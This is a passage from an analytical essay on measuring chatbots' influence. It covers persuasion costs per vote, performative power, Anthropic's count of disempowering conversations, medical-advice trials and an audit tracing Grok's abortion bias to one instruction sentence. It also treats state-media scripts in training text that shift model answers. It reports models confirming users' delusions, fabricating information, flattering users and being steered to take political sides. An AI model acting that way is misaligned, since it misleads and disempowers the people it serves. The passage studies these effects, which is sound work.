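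The comparison of $48–74 with $100 has travelled well, and it is much weaker than it looks. The advertisement keeps 1% of its measured effect and the chatbot keeps all of it. The 1% came from a survey of 12 academics and campaign practitioners, and it was the lowest answer that any of them gave. The median was 14%. Applying the same discount to both sides gives a different picture:

| Share of the survey effect that survives outside the survey | Advertisement, at $50 per thousand views | Chatbot |
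|---|---|---|
| All of it | $1 | $48–74 |
| 14% (median expert) | $7 | about $340–530 |
| 1% (lowest expert) | $100 | $4,800–7,400 |

The published comparison takes its advertisement from the bottom row and its chatbot from the top one. Chen and colleagues state both assumptions and describe the exercise as a way of setting bounds, so the full paper is not misleading. They chose assumptions that favour the chatbot to find out how bad the risk could be.

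Applying the same discount to the chatbot and to advertisements would probably understate the chatbot's effect. The experts answered a question about advertisements, and a person typing replies must be paying some attention. But the team noticed that people recruited through Meta engaged less with the chatbot than the survey participants had. If the true figure for advertisements is $100, the chatbot remains cheaper as long as it keeps at least half to three-quarters of its survey effect, depending on how the campaign recruits. If the true figure is $7, the chatbot isn't cheaper even if it keeps its full survey effect.

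The researchers concluded that limited exposure, more than limited persuasiveness, was holding down chatbots' influence. Prolific has about 110,000 active users in the United States, so talking to every one of them would win 5,500 votes. Of 8,253 people who saw the paid Meta advertisement, only 73 had a conversation in which they wrote at least two messages. At that rate, showing it to 130 million American adults would produce 1.1 million conversations and about 57,000 votes. A month of YouTube advertising would reach 42 million people and win 21,000 votes with a discount factor of 1%, or about 294,000 with the median expert's 14%.

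### Whether the 2025 estimate still holds

Later results change both steps. On acceptance, the 2026 benchmark by Chen, Kalla and Le found that conversations with models on the same tuition question moved opinion about one and a half times as far as a campaign video. If that advantage lasted as well as the earlier effect did, the chatbot's cost would fall from $48–74 to roughly $32–49.

The effect may not last. When Hackenburg and colleagues followed up after five to ten months, the opinion changes they measured again had shrunk to about 15% of their original size. If the 13-point effect from 2025 faded as much, 1.9 points would remain, and the cheapest conversation would cost about $125 per vote still changed on polling day. The human persuaders' effect faded at least as much, so this does not favour the old methods. But a campaign would have to talk to people shortly before the vote, when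 others are also buying their attention.

Exposure has changed more, though how much depends on who is trying to persuade. An outside campaign still has to get strangers to start a conversation, and I know of no evidence that this has become easy. A company that runs a popular chatbot already has users who come on their own, so its only cost is running the model. At 5 cents a conversation and a lasting effect of 5 percentage points, each persuaded voter would cost $1.

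That calculation describes what a company could do if it told its model to take a side and if users wanted to talk about the subject. Neither condition holds for most conversations. Advertising is an intermediate case. PPC Land notes that ChatGPT began showing advertisements to some European users in August 2026, but a sponsored placement beside an answer is closer to the YouTube advertisement than to a debate. So the 2025 finding that exposure is the bottleneck still seems right for a newcomer, though it was never right for a company that already has the audience.

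### The average change per person

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, gave a name to the power that the owner of an audience has. They wanted a way to tell how strong a digital platform is without first deciding which market it competes in, a question that has tied up competition authorities for years. Their answer is to ask how much the platform could change its participants' behaviour by changing its algorithm:

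P = max over f in F of (1/|U|) Σ E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

U is the set of participants and F the set of actions the firm could take, such as deploying a different recommendation system. For each participant u, z(u) is what they do now and z_f(u) is what they would do if the firm took action f. The distance between the two is whatever suits the question. For a video site it might be the difference in hours a viewer spends on radical content. The formula averages this distance over everybody and then takes the action with the largest average. (Strictly it is a supremum, which covers the case where the firm can approach a largest value without reaching it.)

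Because performative power is a maximum over possible actions, it measures potential influence, as channel capacity does, and it also depends on which actions are listed as possible. Unlike channel capacity, it is easy to bound from below, because the best action has at least as large an effect as any other. In the Sichuan trial, sending patients a link lowered the share of visits with a prescription by 4.6 percentage points. If sending the link is among the hospital's possible actions, the hospital's performative power over prescriptions was therefore at least 0.046 per visit.

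Hardt and colleagues connect performative power to what a firm gains by steering people. A video site, for example, makes money by predicting what people will watch. It can improve its predictions by learning from past viewing or by pushing viewers towards habits that are easier to predict. Hardt and colleagues prove that pushing viewers adds little when performative power is low. The firm then has to accept people's habits as they are, much as a small farmer has to accept the market price of wheat.

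In their theoretical model, a monopoly has the most performative power, especially if it can treat each person differently, and competition reduces that power. Two firms offering perfect substitutes can be enough to bring it to zero. I doubt this carries over to language models. In the model, people change their behaviour to get a better result from a firm's algorithm, and with two firms they would switch before going to much trouble. A reader whose opinions a chatbot is nudging goes to no trouble that she notices, so she has no reason to switch.

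### Direction and distance

In the referendum example with a million readers, suppose the model currently recommends B to everyone and the company considers switching to A, which would raise each reader's probability of voting for A from 0.45 to 0.55. Let the distance in the formula be 1 for a reader whose vote changes and 0 for one whose vote doesn't.

If a tenth of the readers follow the model and the others vote the same way whatever it recommends, the switch changes 100,000 votes, and the average distance is 0.1. As with the flats, the same two probabilities also arise if 55% of readers follow the model and 45% do the opposite. The switch then changes every vote, with 550,000 readers moving to A and 450,000 to B. The result of the referendum still moves by 100,000, but the average distance is 1.

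An experiment that randomises the recommendation would give the same results in both populations, so it establishes only the lower bound on the average distance, 0.1. The ordinary average effect, which lets movements in opposite directions cancel, is 0.1 in both populations. It is the right measure for someone who cares about the referendum's result, but the average distance is better for someone who cares about the effect on individual voters.

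Performative power also depends on what the firm is already doing. If the model currently picks each reader's recommendation by coin toss, and a tenth of readers follow it, recommending A to everyone changes the advice for only half of them, so the average distance falls to 0.05. Two companies with identical models can therefore have different performative power because one of them is already steering its users.

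### What an average hides

Suppose one system shifts 100 million people by 0.1 percentage points each, and another shifts 1 million people by 10 points each. The totals are the same:

100,000,000 × 0.001 = 100,000 people
1,000,000 × 0.1 = 100,000 people

The small system's average effect is a hundred times larger, but the two systems change the same number of votes. The small system's effect is also easy to detect in an experiment, while the large system's is nearly impossible to detect. Detecting a shift of 0.1 points near even odds with the usual confidence requires several million people in each group.

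An average also doesn't show who was affected. If the second system's million users belong to a population of 100 million and nobody else uses it, the average shift over the whole population is 0.1 points, the same as for the first system. The difference between the two may not matter for a vote on tuition fees, but it matters a lot for the chance that people stop taking a prescribed medicine. A 10-point shift among a group of psychiatric patients is an emergency, while a 0.1-point shift for everybody is a nuisance to a public health department.

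The choice of U determines which of these pictures one gets. Hardt and colleagues see this flexibility as an advantage because an investigator can choose the group whose relationship with the firm is in question. But it also lets a firm report a small number by choosing a large group.

### Rates of disempowering conversations

When harm is rare and concentrated, people usually count cases. In *Who's in Charge?*, a study done at Anthropic, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) counted cases in 1.5 million consumer conversations on Claude.ai from 12 to 19 December 2025. Software analysed the conversations so that nobody had to read users' private messages.

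A person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't authentically their own, or their actions go against their values. This definition of human disempowerment does not involve channel capacity. A conversation disempowers someone if it moves them in any of these directions. Changing someone's behaviour is not enough, and neither is getting them to defer. A patient who follows a good doctor's advice, for example, is not disempowered.

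A transcript rarely shows what somebody values, so the study mostly measures potential. It grades each conversation from none to severe on separate scales for beliefs, value judgements and actions. A severe grade for beliefs means that the model confirmed a delusion, such as a government plot against the user, or supplied fabricated information. For value judgements, it means that the user systematically handed moral questions to the model, and for actions, that the user handed over many decisions across different parts of life. In one cluster of conversations, the model wrote users' romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending.

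A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first discarded clearly irrelevant conversations, and Claude Opus 4.5 graded the rest. For conversations with moderate or severe potential for harm, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user regretting a message they had sent and writing that "it wasn't me".

Severe potential for distorted beliefs turned up in 0.076% of conversations. The other two kinds were rarer, though each occurred more than once in 10,000. Sharma and colleagues then assume a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day, which turns small rates into large numbers. The first and last rows of this table are their own estimates, and the middle two follow from their rates:

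| What the software found | Share of conversations | Conversations per day at 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential for distorted beliefs | 0.076% | 76,000 |
| Signs that the user's beliefs had in fact become distorted | 0.048% | 48,000 |
| Signs that the user had acted against their own values | 0.018% | 18,000 |
| Severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis | about 1 in 300 | about 300,000 |

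Vulnerability is a circumstance of the user, not an effect of the model, and the study expected it to make disempowerment more likely. The second row isn't a subset of the first, because it includes conversations with moderate potential.

### How far to trust the multiplication

Sampling error is the smallest problem with the estimate of 76,000. A rate of 0.076% in 1.5 million conversations means about 1,140 cases, so the sampling error is about 4,500 either way.

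The volume of 100 million conversations a day is an assumption that Sharma and colleagues call conservative, and it may well be. If each of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users had just one conversation a week, there would be about 170 million conversations and 130,000 severe cases a day. But this estimate of severe cases applies a rate measured on Claude to another company's model and users.

The rate of potential disempowerment depends heavily on who uses the chatbot and for what. About 40% of the Claude conversations concerned software development, and fewer than 1% of those had moderate or severe potential for any of the three kinds of disempowerment. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle did. A chatbot that answered each question exactly as Claude does would have an overall rate at least 0.7 percentage points higher if ten more of every hundred conversations were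 about relationships and ten fewer were about code.

Opus's grades were within one level of a human grader's more than 95% of the time, which is respectable but less reassuring for a category as rare as severe cases. If moderate cases were ten times as common as severe ones, and the software graded one moderate case in twenty as severe, those mistakes would inflate the severe total by half. The first filter, on the other hand, lowered the counts by missing about 10% of the relevant conversations. The authors also note that the signs of actual harm are a lower bound, because users who regret following the model's advice have no particular reason to come back and say so.

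Finally, the 76,000 figure is a count of conversations, not people. Someone who believes that intelligence services are following him may talk about it every day and account for 365 conversations a year. The figure also doesn't measure how many users would have held the same beliefs without the chatbot. In a large share of the severe cases, the model endorsed what the user already thought, and users usually pursued the idea and built on it.

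Given all this, I would trust the 76,000 to within about a factor of three for a chatbot much like Claude.ai, but I would not trust it at all as a count of damaged lives. It is mainly useful for showing that "fewer than one in a thousand" is not a reason to stop looking.

Users gave a thumbs-up more often than usual to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, so a company that trains its models on these ratings could unintentionally raise the rate of such conversations. The rate in the feedback data did rise between late 2024 and late 2025, but the study doesn't establish the cause, and the people who leave feedback may have changed over that time.

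### The four measures side by side

Here are four invented systems, each with a month of use. For the first three, the effect is how much support for a referendum proposal would change if the company switched on the system's most persuasive version. The fourth is a companion chatbot that never mentions politics.

| System | Headcount | Exposure × effect (net extra supporters) | Average change per user, in either direction | Rate × volume (severe conversations) |
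|---|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant: 100 million users, each 0.1 points more in favour; 1 billion conversations, 0.01% severe | 100 million | 100,000 | 0.1 points | 100,000 |
| Campaign chatbot: 1 million users, each 10 points more in favour; 1 million conversations, 0.01% severe | 1 million | 100,000 | 10 points | 100 |
| Flattering chatbot: 10 million users, half 5 points more in favour, half 5 points less; 10 million conversations, 0.01% severe | 10 million | 0 | 5 points | 1,000 |
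| Companion: 1 million users, no change in support; 30 million conversations, 0.5% severe | 1 million | 0 | 0 points | 150,000 |

The general assistant has the most users, the campaign chatbot the largest average change, and the companion the most severe conversations. Only the general assistant would reach the European threshold for very large services, and only if all its users were in the EU. The flattering chatbot has no effect on the referendum result but may have the largest effect on how the losing side feels about it the next day.

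No column can be calculated from the others, and some are much harder to fill in. A company already knows its headcount. The two middle columns require randomised experiments on the people affected. The last requires access to private conversations, and so far that has meant companies studying themselves. The European designation may give outsiders slightly more access. By January 2027, OpenAI must assess the risks ChatGPT poses to elections and its users' mental well-being, among other things. PPC Land lists independent yearly audits and data access for approved researchers among the duties that come with the designation.

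## How much of the influence originates with the model

Everything a language model writes has earlier sources. A reply that recommends flat A may depend on web pages in the model's training text, the developer's later training, a letting agency's instructions and the reader's question. If the agency told the model to recommend flat A, it would be odd to credit the model with all of the effect on the reader, or with none of it. Dividing the credit requires a baseline, and then a way to separate what the model adds from what it relays.

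### Compared with what

Suppose a thousand people ask a model about a sudden, violent headache and a stiff neck, which can be signs of bleeding around the brain. The right advice is to go to hospital immediately, and 600 of them go. How much of that is the model's doing depends on what they would have done otherwise. With invented numbers:

| What people would have used instead | Would have gone to hospital | The model's effect | Information flow from the switch |
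|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing but their own judgement | 350 | 250 more | 0.046 bits |
| A search engine | 580 | 20 more | 0.0003 bits |
| A rival model | 660 | 60 fewer | 0.0028 bits |

The last column gives the interventional information flow when a coin toss decides whether each person gets the model or the alternative. It measures the size of the model's influence in bits, but not its direction. The flow is about nine times as large when the alternative is the rival as when it is the search engine, but compared with the rival, the model keeps people away from hospital.

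All three baselines are legitimate. The first suits people who would otherwise look nothing up, and it usually gives the largest and most quotable number. The second suits a hospital whose patients would otherwise search the web, and the third suits a company choosing between suppliers.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, ran an experiment that included several of these comparisons. They gave 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom medical scenarios and asked them which conditions might be responsible and where the right response fell on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three groups each used a different language model. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or their own knowledge.

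People who used a model named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group had 1.76 times higher odds of naming one, which implies a rate of up to about 48%. The groups did not differ detectably in how well they chose what to do, and together they chose correctly 43% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. For deciding what to do, the models therefore look better than guessing but no better than people's usual methods. For naming the condition, they look worse than those methods. The models date from 2024, so the results may not hold for current ones, but the measured influence will still depend on the baseline.

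The models did much better without the participants, naming a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when given the full scenario. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with a message that left out important information, and the participant supplied more later in only 7 of those. Part of the poor advice therefore originated with the participants.

The baseline also matters in *Large Language Model Chatbot Conversations vs Public Health Materials and Parental HPV* (2025), a trial on vaccinating children against HPV, a virus that can cause cancer. Fifteen days after the intervention, parents who had talked with a chatbot or read official health materials were more willing to vaccinate than parents who had received no message. By day 45, only the official materials still had a detectable effect. Without the reading group, the trial would have shown that a chatbot can raise willingness for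 a while, but not that official materials did so for longer.

People in a baseline group without the product may still use another model. In the Sichuan hospital trial, patients without a link to the hospital's chatbot could still consult a different one, so the trial measured the effect of adding the hospital's chatbot to whatever patients already used. Removing one model from one person also differs from removing every model from everyone. Pourdavood's two Claude models, for example, answered so alike that replacing one with the other might change readers' opinions very little, even if the two together had changed them a great deal.

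### Separating what the model adds

Once there is a baseline, the effect still has to be divided between the model and its sources. *Quantifying intrinsic causal contributions via structure preserving interventions* (Janzing, Blöbaum and colleagues, 2021) uses train delays as an example. Train A runs late, train B waits for it, and train C waits for B. If B had arrived on time, C would have too, so B has a large influence on C's delay. But most of that delay came from A, and B's intrinsic contribution is only what it added to the delay it inherited.

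To make this exact, they write each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term of its own:

Xⱼ = fⱼ(PAⱼ, Nⱼ)

PAⱼ stands for the direct causes (the "parents") of Xⱼ, and Nⱼ is everything else that makes Xⱼ turn out as it does. "Noise" here doesn't mean error. For a train, it is the delay that arises on its own stretch of track. The noise terms are independent of each other. Substituting the equations into one another gives the final outcome as a function of the noise terms alone:

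Xₙ = F(N₁, …, Nₙ)

The intrinsic causal contribution of a variable is the reduction in uncertainty about the outcome from learning that variable's noise term:

ICC(Xⱼ → Xₙ | T) = H(Xₙ | N_T) − H(Xₙ | Nⱼ, N_T)

Here T is the set of variables whose noise terms are already known.

Consider a chain of developer, model and reader. The developer tosses a coin to choose flat A or flat B as the target. The model recommends the target nine times in ten and otherwise the other flat. The reader follows the recommendation 80% of the time, as in the example of the persuader and the adviser. The reader's choice differs from the developer's target if exactly one of the two later steps goes the other way, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. Going down the chain, the uncertainty about the choice falls as follows:

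| What is known | Uncertainty left about the choice | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 bit | |
| The developer's coin | H(0.26) = 0.827 bits | Developer: 0.173 bits |
| Also whether the model departed from the target | H(0.2) = 0.722 bits | Model: 0.105 bits |
| Also whether the reader departed from the recommendation | 0 bits | Reader: 0.722 bits |

The information flow from recommendation to choice is 0.278 bits. This includes all the influence that passes through the model, even if it originates with the developer. The intrinsic contribution measure attributes 0.173 bits to the developer and the remaining 0.105 bits to the model.

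If we learn the noise terms in an order other than going down the chain, each contribution changes, so Janzing and colleagues average over all the orders using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory. The averaged contributions are 0.53 bits for the developer, 0.17 for the model and 0.30 for the reader. They still add up to 1 bit, but depend on details that no experiment on the chain can reveal. The calculation assumes that a fifth of readers do the opposite of what the model recommends. If instead 60% follow the model and the rest choose at random, the recommendations and choices look the same, but the averaged contributions become 0.36, 0.11 and 0.53. Janzing and colleagues accept a single order when the order of events in time determines it. The chain from developer to reader arguably qualifies, and the figures in the table are the same under both assumptions about readers.

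Leaving someone out of the chain also changes who gets the credit. An analyst who doesn't know about the developer's coin would start the chain at the recommendation and credit the model with all 0.278 bits. Janzing and colleagues regard this as unavoidable, since anyone unaware of a text's original source will credit whoever passed it on. But the developer has sources too, including the people who wrote the training text, so the developer's share depends on how far back the analyst traces the chain.

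### When randomness counts as a contribution

The model's 0.105 bits come entirely from the one reply in ten that departs from the developer's target. If those departures are accidents of the software's random choice of words, the measure credits the model for being unreliable:

| How often the model recommends the target | Developer's contribution | Model's contribution | Readers in 1,000 who change flats if the target changes |
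|---|---|---|---|
| Always | 0.278 bits | 0 bits | 600 |
| 90% | 0.173 bits | 0.105 bits | 480 |
| 75% | 0.066 bits | 0.212 bits | 300 |
| 50% | 0 bits | 0.278 bits | 0 |

In the last row, the model ignores the developer and chooses by its own coin toss. Its measured contribution is the largest possible, even though it doesn't steer readers towards any particular outcome.

Bean and colleagues describe two participants who sent a model very similar messages about symptoms of a brain haemorrhage. One got advice to seek emergency care, and the other got advice to lie down in a dark room. If chance in the sampling caused the difference, it could have led to a reader's death. But the messages weren't identical, so the wording may explain some of the difference.

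Sending the model each message many times would show how much of the influence originates with the model. Janzing and colleagues call this kind of test a structure-preserving intervention, because it leaves a variable's dependence on its causes intact and redraws only its noise. Nobody can rerun a past train journey this way, but it is easy to regenerate a language model's response to the same message.

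The model's random sampling has little effect on the total vote of a large audience. Suppose a million readers vote on two proposals with the same probabilities, and the developer chooses one target for all of them. Changing the target moves 480,000 votes, while the model's random departures from it, which are separate for each reader, move the total by a standard deviation of only 180 votes. Janzing and colleagues allow variance to be used in place of entropy. By that measure, the developer accounts for 23% of the variation in a single vote, the model for 13% and the reader for 64%. The developer accounts for more than 99.999% of the variation in the total.

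Training also involves chance, such as the order in which the model sees the documents, and these accidents happen once and then affect every instance. If one of them left a model with a slight preference for riskier pensions, nobody upstream would have chosen that preference, and it would push all readers in the same direction. Such a preference is more plausibly the model's own contribution than sampling noise is. But measuring it would mean training the model several times and comparing the results, which is expensive. In a study of only the finished model, the preference is fixed and so contributes zero bits. Janzing and colleagues address a similar objection in a footnote on trains. They argue that a delay everyone can expect is a fault in the timetable, while variation in the delay shows a problem in running the train. If a model recommends the same flat to everyone, most people would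 want to know about that fixed tendency, which corresponds to the fault in the timetable.

### One sentence in Grok's instructions

X's "Explain this post" button asks Grok for background on a post. X publishes the instructions that go with the request, so Tsirtsis and colleagues could send them to Grok themselves and then remove parts. They used 78 posts about abortion, half pro-choice and half pro-life. Grok responded to each post five times, making three one-sentence claims each time, and an OpenAI model classified each of the 1,170 claims as for, against or neutral.

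When the post was pro-choice, 35% of Grok's claims supported it and 10% opposed it. When the post was pro-life, most of the claims supported it and 4% opposed it. Tsirtsis and colleagues summarise the asymmetry as a support bias:

support bias = P(pro-life claim | pro-life post) − P(pro-choice claim | pro-choice post)

It came to 0.24, with a 95% interval from 0.09 to 0.38.

The instructions contain four guidelines, and Tsirtsis and colleagues repeated the test four times, leaving out a different one each time. The third guideline calls for "truthful and based insights, challenging mainstream narratives" ("based" is internet slang for unapologetic). Adding it to the other three raised the support bias by 0.20 (interval 0.11 to 0.28). Without it, the remaining bias was not statistically significant. With 78 posts, the test could have missed a small bias, so the result doesn't show that Grok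 is neutral without the guideline.

This is good evidence that most of the bias depends on a sentence that X could easily delete. It is weaker evidence that the bias originates in that sentence, which doesn't mention abortion. Grok's training must help explain why "challenging mainstream narratives" produces pro-life claims, and the same words might push another model the other way or have no effect. The bias may come from the combination of the sentence and the training, as in Pearl's example of a patient who recovers only if he takes both the drug and aspirin. Separating their effects would require giving the same guidelines to other models, which the audit did not do.

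The audit measured what Grok wrote, not what readers came to believe or whether the tilt builds up as it does in the opinion-dynamics model.

### News scripts in the training text

*State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) traces influence back to the training data. China's government writes some news articles itself and directs newspapers to print them. Waight and colleagues compared these articles, along with others from an official app, with the Chinese part of CulturaX, a public collection of web text for training models. About 3.1 million documents, or 1.64%, overlapped heavily with the official texts, about 41 times as many as came from Chinese Wikipedia. Only 12% of the matches were on known government or news sites. The rest had spread to other web pages, so a developer who excluded official sites would still have collected them.

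To test whether such text changes a model's answers, they trained copies of Llama 2, an open model from Meta with 13 billion parameters and very little Chinese in its original training. The copies were each trained on scripted news, other state-controlled news about similar topics, or ordinary Chinese web pages. Every copy then received the same English training in answering questions. GPT-4o compared each copy's answers to 144 questions about Chinese politics with those of the original model.

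After 6,400 scripted articles, the new model gave the answer more favourable to the Chinese government in almost 80% of comparisons when the questions were in Chinese, compared with 50% for an even split. This percentage reflects how often the answers were more favourable, not by how much, but some of the changes were large. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is, but after 64,000 scripted articles, the model answered that China is a democratic country.

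Training on other state-controlled news and on ordinary Chinese web pages also made answers more favourable, though less so than training on the scripts did. The figure of almost 80% therefore combines the effect of the scripts with the effect of training on more Chinese text of any kind. Comparing the model trained on the scripts with the one trained on ordinary web pages isolates what the government's wording adds. Comparing it with the one trained on other state news is a stricter test, because the topics and dates are roughly the same.

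Waight and colleagues call the experiment a demonstration of a plausible mechanism. The model was trained on the scripts last, and models tend to be influenced more by text from late in training. Commercial models are also trained on far more other text. Waight and colleagues therefore asked commercial models the same questions in Chinese and in English, since answers in a language draw more heavily on training text in that language. Human raters found the Chinese answer more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions not about China, they picked it 52.8% of the time, close to chance. Those models are now old, but Solomon Messing, a co-author, has repeated the tests on current ones and reports that the main findings hold.

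Differences between a model's answers in different languages could have causes other than state media, such as what ordinary Chinese speakers write. For models built in China, regulation can also affect the answers. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* distinguishes biases that a model inherits from its training text from restrictions that regulators require companies to impose. Waight and colleagues found that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, gave more pro-China answers than GPT-4o to 99% of their questions, but that comparison can't show how much of the difference came from state influence on the training text and how much from rules the developer had to follow.

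State media can reach a model through its training data or, after training, when it searches the web to answer a question. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026) studies both routes, using 118 million state media articles. Counting only the articles' readers would understate their reach, because some people receive their content in a chatbot's words.

### Who gets the credit

One can argue for crediting the model with everything that passes through it. Testers can examine its answers without knowing where they came from, and a person who stops using the model stops receiving all of them. The model could also have relayed something else. Janzing and colleagues imagine three authors who each add a section to a document. The last author wrote only the final section, but he saw the other two and could have corrected them, so he can share the blame for the mistakes in them. A model that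 repeats a false claim from its training text may be in a similar position if it also contains the information that would refute it.

Janzing and colleagues also give a contrasting example. The driver of a bank's money van could steal the money, but nobody lists him among the influences on the bank's revenue unless such thefts are reasonably likely. By that standard, a model that almost never departs from its instructions contributes little influence of its own, even if departing from them could have had a large effect.

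Crediting the developer makes sense because the developer chooses the training text, decides how to adjust the model and can retrain it. Those decisions affect all instances together. But the developer didn't write the news scripts, and Waight and colleagues believe the influence they found has so far been unintentional. An operator can also add a guideline that the developer never sees. The operator and developer belong to the same corporate group in the case of X and Grok, but not in the case of a letting agency that uses another company's model.

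The last option is to credit the influence to the whole arrangement of weights, instructions and search tools that produces the text. This avoids dividing an effect that needs both a guideline and a particular model. Patients in the headache example also need to know the effect of the whole product, since that is what they use. The drawback is that the result applies only to that product, so an audit of "Explain this post" is weak evidence about the reach of the same Grok model in a tax adviser's software.

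In the referendum version of the chain, with a million readers and one target for everybody, the choice changes a reach measure as follows:

| Who gets the credit | Bits per reader | Effect on the vote total |
|---|---|---|
| The model, for everything it relays | 0.278 | 600,000 votes if every recommendation changes from B to A |
| The model, for what it adds | 0.105 | Random variation of about 180 votes |
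| The developer | 0.173 | 480,000 votes if the target changes from B to A |
| Developer and model together | 0.278 | 480,000 votes, plus the random variation |

The first and third rows add up to 0.451 bits, more than the reader receives from the recommendation, because both rows count what the developer sent through the model. Intrinsic contributions avoid this double counting, but they can be large when the effect on the result is small. In the second row, a contribution of more than a third of the bits corresponds to almost no effect.

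If we credit the whole system with the influence, we have to define that system to exclude the reader. Otherwise, a product that repeats a preference the reader has already mentioned would get credit for her own opinion.
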